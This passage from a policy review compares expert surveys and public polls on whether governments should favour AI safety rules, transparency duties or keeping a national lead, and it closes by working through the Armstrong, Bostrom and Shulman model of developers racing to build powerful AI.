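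Both forecasts matter to the choice of priority, but neither is enough to settle it. An expert who expects dozens of frontier developers has reason to doubt that any national lead will last long enough to be worth a large sacrifice in safety, but might also conclude that safety rules in one country would not affect most developers. Similarly, a person who is pessimistic about governance might think that a country must stay ahead because no common rules are coming, while another pessimist might think that it must therefore write strong rules of its own.

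Brandt and Segal blur forecasts and preferences when they compare CFR's experts with the public. They cite a poll in which 74% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and add that the experts were "similarly concerned" because only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace. The experts were assessing institutions, whereas the public was saying that the government should do more. Many of the experts probably did want more regulation, since they named the capture of regulators by powerful AI companies as a leading concern, along with job losses and democratic decline.

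When asked about possible turning points, over 70% of the experts thought that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, and a similar share thought a serious AI accident would. They regarded a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a broad treaty, while 53% thought a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance. More surprisingly, 43% thought a binding treaty would leave frontier AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, where treaties limited how many countries could have the weapons. If that is right, an international safety agreement could also protect the leaders' advantage, and safety regulation and a competitive edge would conflict less than they seem to.

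Only 32% of CFR members aged 65 or over expected frontier AI to remain in a few hands, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The overall majority expecting dozens of developers therefore partly reflects the age of CFR's members.

### Economists on slowing AI

Economists were asked to compare slowing AI directly with leaving its pace to the market. The University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets regularly asks panels of prominent economists whether they agree with a statement. *Regulating AI* covers two of its polls, one of the US panel and one of the European panel. Both date from June 2024, the month of two events it mentions. One is an interview given "earlier this month" by Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief antitrust lawyer, and the other is a deal between two American agencies to divide up their investigations of AI companies.

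The Americans voted on the statement that potential harms from AI "are better assessed by market deployment" than by trying to slow research and implementation. The Europeans voted on the reverse, that slowing AI would be a more effective way to assess harms than releasing it and checking afterwards. The table groups the individual votes by which approach they favored.

| Position | US panel | European panel |
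|---|---|---|
| Market release is the better way to assess harms | 8 agreed | 11 disagreed that slowing is better |
| Slowing is better, or market release is not | 11 disagreed that market release is better | 10 agreed |
| Uncertain | 17 | 18 |
| No opinion | 2 | 0 |
| Did not answer | 8 | 8 |

In total, 21 votes point towards caution, 19 point towards the market, and 35 are uncertain. The Clark Center weights its published percentages by how confident each economist felt on a scale of 1 to 10, which makes the panels look slightly more decided. In its US poll, 47% of those who took a position or said they were uncertain chose "uncertain", but weighting lowers this to 40%.

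Eleven economists disagreed in each poll, but their disagreement meant opposite things. Rejecting one approach did not necessarily mean supporting the other, and several of the 11 Americans who disagreed did not support a slowdown. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate known for his work on climate economics, rejected the American statement with the words "Neither actually. Need oversight". Daron Acemoglu, also a Nobel laureate, wanted both more competition and much better regulation, and thought society might have to slow the largest companies' investments to steer AI in a better direction. Bengt Holmström also disagreed with the statement, but warned against overbearing regulation.

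The economists' reasons resemble those that divide the security panel. David Autor objected that "not every dangerous product should be first released on the market" and examined afterwards. Oliver Hart saw no reason to think the market would protect people from AI's harms, and wanted regulation and better corporate governance. Eric Maskin, who was uncertain, compared AI to gene editing, where scientists can probably assess and guard against some risks in advance. His view allows for safety tests before release without a general slowdown, an option the survey statement did not include.

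Several economists doubted that AI development could be slowed. Steven Kaplan thought experimentation would happen whatever regulators did. Robert Shimer, though uncertain overall, argued that no country can stop AI research alone, and that an American slowdown would make researchers elsewhere more likely to develop the leading systems, "with potentially greater harm". In the Clark Center's European poll, Jan Pieter Krahnen predicted that a coordinated international slowdown "is not going to happen" and concluded that it was better to be among the leaders. Lubos Pastor argued that countries can slow only themselves and will soon fall behind if they do.

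These arguments are about what other countries would do and have little to do with how dangerous AI is. An economist could accept all of them and still support a slowdown that every country joined. The worry about rivals is also a weaker objection to rules that cause little delay. Antoinette Schoar thought slowing adoption would only make a country less competitive, but she favoured better data privacy rules and giving consumers ownership of their data, which she said could even improve competition.

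Christian Leuz voted "uncertain" and was unsure whether anyone could slow AI effectively, especially across borders, but he still concluded that society needs corporate governance and some rules for AI. He argued that slowing AI companies will be even harder once they have huge profits and lobbying power.

In a poll two months earlier, European economists considered whether the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, would put European technology companies at a substantial disadvantage. ANSA's *Experts uncertain about impact of AI Act on EU tech firms* (2024) reports that only 2% strongly agreed and 16% disagreed, and that uncertainty prevailed.

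The comments explain some of the hesitation. Krahnen feared falling behind in a slowdown but was much less worried about the AI Act, because it applies to everyone who wants to operate in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Jan Eeckhout thought companies might adopt the European rules worldwide, and that delayed or haphazard regulation would be worse for the industry than the act itself. Olivier Blanchard, who had read part of the law, thought its complexity might drive some entrepreneurs out of the EU. Leuz argued that unequal rules put European companies at a disadvantage, but that restrictions can still be right if an activity imposes large risks on others.

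In the Clark Center's poll on the AI Act, only Luis Garicano connected transparency with the competitive edge. He expected the law to raise compliance costs, but also to encourage open source and transparency, which "could facilitate catch up". He thought the overall effect was probably negative. For a leading country like the United States, transparency could weaken its edge, since some of the disclosures that help Europe catch up would come from American companies.

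### Which policies economists would support

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts and policy views from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Some of the economists came from the Clark Center's US panel. The economists considered six concrete policies, mostly about work and income, none of which was a disclosure duty or a safety rule.

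A "Manhattan Project for AI" was the closest to a policy for a competitive edge. The federal government would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure, funded by a new 0.7% sales tax. Economists expected this to add about 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth by 2030, more than any of the other five policies.

It is unclear how many economists supported it. The paper's text puts their support at 55.8%, but the accompanying chart appears to show 55.8% for the AI experts and 34.6% for the economists. The chart is probably right, because its numbers for the other policies follow the same order and match the text. Either way, more economists (71.8%) supported retraining workers who lose their jobs to automation, even though they expected it to add less to growth, so they were not judging policies by growth alone.

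A policy that would raise the cost of AI also did badly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that 45.9% of economists opposed taxing AI companies' heavy electricity use and giving the proceeds to consumers. Economists who opposed the tax may still support safety tests, and those who opposed the Manhattan Project may still care about a national lead. Respondents judged each policy together with its funding, so some may have liked the AI spending but disliked the sales tax.

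The forecasts may help explain why neither policy was a favourite. On average, the economists gave only a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 2.5% overall, and 3.5% even assuming rapid progress. People who expect such gradual economic change have less reason to spend heavily on winning a race, and perhaps less reason to fear what the winner will build. Karger and colleagues asked about support without specifying how fast AI would progress, so someone who expects rapid progress might have answered very differently if told to assume it.

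Economists' views may have shifted since then. In July 2026, hundreds of prominent economists signed a joint statement on AI's opportunities and risks (Axios, 2026). The signatories, who also included nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees (SiliconANGLE, 2026), warned of "large-scale job displacement" and pointed to possible major gains in living standards. But only people who agree with a public letter sign it, so it can't show how many of the 35 economists who were uncertain in 2024 have since made up their minds.

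## What experts rank first when given a list of policy goals

A ranking question improves on most of the surveys so far because respondents have to put one goal above another. In *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a panel of European AI experts ranked five goals of AI governance. The item that included transparency came first, but it also covered two other goals, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

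### Five goals and 21 rankings

The researchers, from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-nine took part: ten from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine academics, seven policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and three from industry. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which closed in June, but only 12 answered both.

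The study was a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi study meant to map disagreement rather than reduce it. The second questionnaire mentioned only general findings from the first. It had no ranking questions because participants had found them hard to answer. The result is therefore a single vote by 21 people, none of whom revised their ranking after seeing anyone else's.

Each expert gave the most important goal a 1 and the least important a 5. The researchers then added up the ranks, so a lower total means a higher priority.

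| Goal | Total | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness of AI systems in different sectors | 59 | 2.81 |
| Regulating access to computing power and the use of data | 63 | 3.00 |
| Safety of advanced models, through evaluations and restrictions on development | 63 | 3.00 |
| Reducing the concentration of power, through antitrust and open-source policies | 64 | 3.05 |
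| Citizen participation in AI policy | 66 | 3.14 |

Ojanen and colleagues describe transparency, fairness and trustworthiness as the top priority, followed by evaluating the safety of advanced models. But safety tied for second place with computing power and data, and all five totals are very close to 63, the total for a goal whose average rank is exactly in the middle. If all 21 experts had ranked the goals at random, the totals would have differed by at least this much about 97% of the time. The order is therefore almost no evidence of what European experts in general would put first.

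The experts disagreed more about transparency than about safety. Only a few combinations of ranks fit the averages and spreads that the researchers published. In all of them, seven or eight people put the goal of transparency, fairness and trustworthiness first, more than put any other goal first, and six or seven put it last. Only two or three people put safety first, two or three put it last, and between 12 and 15 put it third.

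Some experts may have ranked a goal last by mistake. On most of the questionnaire's other scales 5 was the highest score, so an expert who confused the scales could have given a favourite goal a 5, which meant last place here. If several did, the transparency entry was more popular than it appears from its total.

### Three goals in one entry

Experts could have chosen the top entry for reasons other than transparency, so even a large win for it would not have shown that they put transparency first. An expert who worries about banks using biased software to approve loans could choose it because of fairness, without caring much about what AI companies disclose. "Trustworthiness" is broader still. A model that helps people build weapons isn't trustworthy, so even someone whose main concern was safety could have chosen this entry. The entry also refers to AI systems in different sectors, such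 as health or finance, whereas a disclosure law like California's applies to the developers of frontier AI.

Another question covered fairness and transparency separately. When 22 experts were asked to pick up to three prominent risks to democratic societies, nine picked bias and discrimination and four picked opaque AI systems. This suggests that more people put the combined entry first for fairness than for transparency. Suppose that of eight people who put it first, four did so for fairness, two for trustworthiness and two for transparency. If the three goals had been listed separately, transparency would then have had about as many first places as safety.

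The safety entry had a similar problem, because it combined evaluations with restrictions on developing models. When the researchers asked about severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, 48% of the panel thought them desirable and 24% undesirable. An expert who wanted evaluations but no restrictions had good reason to rank the entry in the middle, which may partly explain why so many did.

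The order also changed with the wording. In the same questionnaire, the experts ranked seven emerging issues in AI governance. "Misalignment and safety risks of advanced AI models" had an average rank of 3.76, ahead of "ethical and trustworthy AI systems in general" at 4.33. Safety had ranked below an entry quite similar to the second one when the question was about governance goals rather than emerging issues.

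### Where competitiveness stood

Competitiveness was not among the five goals, so the experts could not rank it first. Another question, which did include it, asked them to rate the importance of five aims for future AI governance in the European Union on a scale from 1 to 5. "Global competitiveness and innovations" scored 74, just ahead of safety and security at 73 and "ethics, transparency and trustworthiness" at 71. Ojanen and colleagues left these scores out of their main results as unreliable, because some experts had treated the question as a ranking and used each number only once. Anyone who gave their favourite aim a 1, as in the other ranking questions, would have lowered its score.

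Other answers suggest that this panel would not have put a competitive edge first. Making sure that regulation doesn't stifle innovation came last among the seven emerging issues. Only three experts listed overly strict regulation among the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, while 12 listed the concentration of power in large American companies.

Many of the experts wanted Europe to build more of its own AI capacity. On a five-point scale of agreement, public AI infrastructure averaged 4.42 and support for start-ups 3.95, but growing large European AI companies averaged 2.79. One expert proposed spending €100 billion over ten years on a public research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another wanted Europe to escape the "AI race mentality" and ask what its societies need. Someone who favours the research centre might well support a competitive edge in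 a survey, unless the question defined it as having a European rival to OpenAI.

A panel with more people from industry would probably have answered differently, and Ojanen and colleagues warn that this panel's makeup may have produced more faith in formal regulation. The date also matters because the EU has moved towards economic competitiveness since mid-2024 and proposed simplifying its AI Act.

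The panel agreed much more on enforcement than on goals. On how to keep European AI rules up to date, 84% thought it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce them, and 80% rejected relying on industry to regulate itself. This is evidence against leaving disclosure to voluntary promises, but it doesn't favour safety regulation over transparency, because governments have to enforce disclosure laws too.

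### Why a list of risks is not a list of policies

A much larger panel ranked dangers instead of goals. For the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 participants in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. Unlike the European experts, these participants saw charts of the group's ratings and other people's reasons, and could then change their own ratings.

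The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they estimated how likely five levels of harm were by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among them. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants did this first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic" measures that were worth their cost. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

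| Risk | Average severity without new measures (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The severity scores are too close together for their order to mean much. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but they come from specialists judging risks in their own fields. Such specialists often give higher odds of disaster than superforecasters do.

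All the participants also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (both 21.6%). Lack of transparency did not make the top five, so at most 21.6% of participants picked it. Yet more participants claimed expertise in it than in any other risk (163 of 272).

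The panel may still have valued disclosure laws. The study defined lack of transparency as difficulty in understanding or explaining how AI systems make decisions, and a company could publish every test result and still be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer. One participant argued that a lack of transparency has no meaningful effect on society in itself, because the harm shows up under other risks. On that view, disclosure might reduce many of the dangers on the list without appearing there itself. A competitive edge was even less likely to appear, because the list included racing to release unsafe systems as a danger but had no entry for falling behind competitors.

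To turn a ranking of risks into a ranking of policies, a government would also need to know how much each policy reduces a risk, what it costs and who pays. In the table, dangerous capabilities are more likely than competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe, but pragmatic measures lower each probability by about ten percentage points. If those measures cost the same, a government would have no reason to address dangerous capabilities first.

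But the participants had to imagine the measures themselves. One thought much of the improvement would come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic security. Another imagined limits on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. These two people might vote for different laws, but the average combines their estimates as if they had assessed the same policy.

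MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, states that "experts point to three implications", including that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement, but the panel never voted on these implications. The full paper acknowledges that the researchers did not ask which measures would work or which governments should adopt. Many participants are also co-authors of the paper, so they presumably accept its conclusions, but co-authorship is closer to signing a joint statement than to answering a survey.

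The panel's ratings of who is responsible for dealing with each risk were the closest it came to a view on policy. For nearly every risk, the typical participant considered both the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, highly or primarily responsible. This suggests that participants would not want to leave the risks to companies alone, but it does not show whether they would rather have governments demand information or set limits.

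### Tests that both camps need

Technical experts put a lot of weight on finding out what models can do. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. For each area they knew, the researchers judged how much success would reduce the risk of severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

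Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, was also in the top five. Nine people rated it, but only three or four rated each of the other four areas, so one or two enthusiastic raters could have changed their order.

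O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and policy out of their survey, so it can't show whether these experts prefer disclosure or binding limits. Better evaluations would help with either, since both depend on reliable test results.

They based their method partly on an older survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that these companies should let outsiders audit their models. The same share agreed that they should assess risks before releasing a model and test it for dangerous capabilities.

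The list also included forms of disclosure, such as publishing the results of risk assessments. A majority of respondents supported every practice except one, and average support was about 85%. Support that broad doesn't show which practices they would put first. Respondents were also describing what responsible companies should do, and some may not have wanted governments to require it.

### Two readings of a high rank

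Transparency could rank high on a list of goals because experts think it matters most, or because it is the measure that fewest of them oppose. Few are likely to oppose it because people who want safety regulation need the information, and those who worry about keeping a national lead may consider disclosure a less burdensome alternative to licences and compulsory tests.

The European ranking doesn't fit either explanation well. If most experts thought transparency mattered most, the combined entry should have received more than seven or eight of the 21 first places, especially since it also included fairness and trustworthiness. If it were just the option nobody minded, six or seven people would be unlikely to rank it last. However, an expert who considers disclosure useful but weak could rank it fifth out of five and still vote for it.

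Other surveys give some reason to doubt that experts care about transparency above all. Hardly anyone in the London survey named a lack of transparency as their main worry, and it was not among the top five concerns in the MIT study, although both questions were about dangers rather than remedies. Few experts in the 2023 survey objected to disclosure, but few objected to audits or safety tests either.

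Low opposition is probably the better explanation, mainly because transparency requires less of each side than the alternatives. The evidence is thin, since none of these studies recorded both the single policy each respondent would choose and any they would vote against.

A survey could settle this by offering experts three bills. The first would make frontier developers publish their safety plans, test results and serious incidents. The second would ban them from releasing a model until it had passed an outside safety test, and the third would tighten controls on selling advanced chips to rivals. Experts would first vote for or against each bill separately, then choose one, knowing that the other two could not pass for five years.

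If half the experts chose the disclosure bill in the final question, they would be putting transparency first. If only 15% chose it but hardly anyone voted against it when it was offered alone, its popularity would come from a lack of opponents. In that case, a government that passed only a disclosure law would be doing something most experts supported, but few would be getting what they most wanted.

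The survey would also have to tell respondents that each bill would pass if chosen and that the government would enforce all three equally well. Otherwise, some would choose disclosure because they expected nothing stronger to succeed. This could be common, since 81% of the European panel thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up.

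## How the public answers when the trade-off is put directly

Pollsters have asked the public to choose between AI safety and a national lead much more often than researchers have asked experts to. The public's answers can't stand in for expert opinion, but so many pollsters, mostly American, have asked versions of this question that comparing their results shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

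### An experiment in seven countries

The most careful evidence comes from a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between policy packages with randomly varied features. The polling company Dynata recruited them from online panels in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

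Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

The experiment varied each feature of the proposals at random, so half of the safety proposals came from governments and half from companies, and the innovation proposals were split the same way. If every safety proposal had come from a government and every innovation proposal from a company, a preference for the safety proposals could have reflected distrust of companies rather than support for safety. Over thousands of choices, the two groups of proposals differed on average only in their purpose, so any gap in how often people chose them must come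 from the purpose.

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each.

The 12-point figure understates how strongly people favored safety over innovation when they had to choose between them. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the decision. When the purposes differed, about 60% must have picked safety and 40% innovation.

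Respondents weighed all three features at once, so the experiment also shows which mattered most. The purpose of a rule mattered about four times as much as who wrote it. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that people would prefer national safety rules written by companies to international innovation rules written by governments.

Randomly varying the proposals also offsets some careless answering. People picked the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, a bias almost as large as the effect of safety. This bias cancels out because safety proposals appeared first as often as second. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

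The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in the other five countries favoured international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People in the two leading AI powers may therefore be less willing to share control over the rules.

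However, the proposals mentioned no rival, so a respondent could choose safety over innovation without expecting their country to fall behind. The 12 points therefore measure the weight of safety against innovation in general, not against a competitive edge.

### What happens when a poll names the rival

Americans value a national lead in AI when they don't have to give anything up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of the 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND, a research organisation, funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. It concluded that the public seems to agree that "winning that race should be a top national priority", but respondents didn't compare the race with any other priority.

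In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The total, 77%, is close to RAND's figure. The public may appear less keen on leadership if only the 43% is reported, but the two results differ mainly in which answers the pollsters counted.

Large majorities also accept delay for the sake of safety when pollsters do not mention a rival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

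Other polls include foreign competition in the trade-off. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that set a careful approach against rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by his polling company, Change Research. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes the main findings of a September Politico poll. The table gives the key phrase from each question or, for Change Research, Fox News and Politico, from the published account of the question.

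| Poll | Key phrase | Stated cost of choosing safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | "world leader in AI development and use" | No safety option | 72% rated its importance 6 or more out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | No safety option | 43% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | "even if it slows down AI development" | Delay | 86% for safety standards, 9% against |
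| Balara for Fox News, December 2025 | "to stay ahead of countries like China" | Less chance of staying ahead, by implication | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "stay ahead of foreign competitors" | Less help for companies to stay ahead, by implication | 69% for a focus on safety review, 19% on opportunity |
| Swartz for Change Research, April 2026 | "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | Possible loss of the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
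| Goddard on Politico, September 2026 | "slow down and potentially fall behind" | Delay and possible loss of the lead | Split |

Support for safety is overwhelming when the only downside is delay, but there is no clear majority for it in the Politico poll, where the downsides are a slowdown and possibly falling behind. Naming China doesn't always make much difference, though. When Fox News asked another question in May 2026, this time without mentioning a rival, 80% put protecting the public interest first and 19% put promoting innovation first, according to Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. That is almost the same split as in the December question that mentioned China.

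An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested the effect more directly by asking the same people twice. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. Half still preferred limits. A series of questions about the threat may change more minds than a passing mention of China.

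The difference between the Change Research and Politico results probably has more to do with what each asked people to accept. "Stricter rules" could mean a safety test that takes a few weeks, whereas "slow down" makes delay the aim of the policy. Timing may also have contributed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was opposing one because of China. That gave his supporters a new reason to dislike the idea.

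Yet *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled that same month, September, held that view. If Politico's respondents held similar views, many people who think AI is developing too fast would still hesitate to slow it down at the risk of the country falling behind.

Another weakness of all the questions about losing a lead is that many Americans don't believe their country has one. In Pew's June survey, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure. A voter who thinks China is already winning can accept "ceding the lead" without giving anything up, or may want to go faster to catch up. The word "potentially" makes the trade-off vaguer still, since it covers both a remote chance of losing the lead and a near certainty. None of the seven questions in the table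 includes an estimate of how many months of the lead a safety rule would take away.

### The same voters, two different winners

Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey gave apparently opposite priorities on two questions. On the question shown in the table, 69% preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. On a later question, 71% put keeping AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers "the freedom to innovate", which 17% chose. At least 40% of respondents must have picked both majority options.

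These answers are consistent, since voters chose safety over freedom for companies in one question and strategic advantage over freedom for companies in the other. The survey included no question that set safety against strategic advantage. Advocates of safety regulation could quote the first result and advocates of a competitive edge the second, but neither result shows which of the two goals voters put first.

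The wording also favored the winning options. The safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the alternative named no harm from losing to a competitor. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, shows that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support was highest when the alternative was no regulation, and lowest for national security testing that critics said could "slow down American AI development".

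A separate question about working with other countries on shared safety standards included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Support fell to 55%, with 26% opposed. The objection also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the point about China alone.

### Who pays for the polls

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit, describes its research as independent. It publishes its full questions, so readers can easily find the problems with them, but its report consistently presents the results as support for binding oversight. Change Research published its own survey and uses it to advertise its data service. News organisations like Fox News and Politico have no direct stake in the policy, but surprising results bring them readers.

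Other sponsors have more obvious interests. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from TechNet, an association of technology companies, found that 69% of voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey sponsored by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. The two findings can both be right, because someone can worry about China and still care more about guardrails.

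*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness, and the result is more convincing because it goes against that sponsor's interest.

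The September poll that Labow reports avoids some of these difficulties because respondents rated several goals on the same scale and came from a randomly recruited panel. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between the goals, but the 30-point gap suggests which one most people would protect. The poll doesn't show how many would accept a particular safety rule if it reduced the lead by a given amount.

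### Experts and the public

The public and the experts were rarely asked the same question, so these results do not show that the public is more cautious. One exception is Pew's question about too much or too little regulation, which the two groups answered almost identically. The security practitioners could answer "balanced" when asked about speed and safety, whereas the AI Policy Institute offered voters only two approaches and "not sure". If the practitioners had been asked the voters' question, they might have answered much as the public did.

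The seven-country experiment hints at how experts might differ from the wider public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the first group. This gap may partly reflect where people in the group live. In India, 48% of respondents fell into the high-income band for their country, compared with 13% in the United States, so the group probably contained many Indians. India had one of the weakest preferences for safety overall. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as much as everyone else.

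A conjoint experiment with experts would be more useful than further guesses from the public. The security survey is the most obvious candidate for this format, because its scale from speed to safety didn't say what people would have to give up for either. Practitioners could choose between policies that varied in whether companies must publish test results, whether models must pass an outside test, and how much the American lead over China shrinks (zero, three or six months). If requiring an outside test raised support for a policy about as much as losing three months lowered it, that would suggest practitioners value the test at roughly three months of lead.

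Even 111 practitioners could provide useful answers. If each compared nine pairs of policies, they would make 999 choices, about 570 of them between policies that differed on a given two-option feature. The margin of error on the share choosing one option would be at least four percentage points, and somewhat more because each person's answers tend to be similar. That is precise enough to clearly detect a 60–40 preference for safety, but not a 53–47 preference.

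A conjoint experiment would also help the European panel, because it could vary transparency, fairness and trustworthiness separately, but the panel would need many more participants. The London survey of AI researchers had enough respondents that each would need to compare only one or two pairs of options, and a conjoint version could also vary which country held the lead.

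## Formal models of racing, safety and information

Pollsters leave respondents to guess how a rival would react if their own country became more careful. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out that reaction with formal models, in which imaginary developers or governments choose whatever serves them best, given what the others do. These models can show the conditions under which a lead, a safety rule or a disclosure duty makes a race safer, but not how dangerous AI is, because the modeller picks the numbers.

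### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

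A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Full precautions cost one unit of speed, so this lead would pay for 30% of them while keeping the leader level with a rival that takes none. Write L for the lead, e for enmity and s for the leader's safety level. The laggard has two options:

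- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the laggard expects s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake by setting its own safety level just below s − L. It then wins and expects about s − L.

The laggard accepts defeat as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1.

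With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, because a 20% chance of success is better than an expected payoff of zero from losing. At enmity 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes or not.

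| Lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

### What a lead, a truce and a rule each do

Risk in this table falls as the lead grows and as enmity declines, so it can be cited both by those who want a competitive edge and by those who want better relations with China. Until the leader reaches full safety, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. But one policy may change both the lead and enmity. For example, if export controls on chips raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

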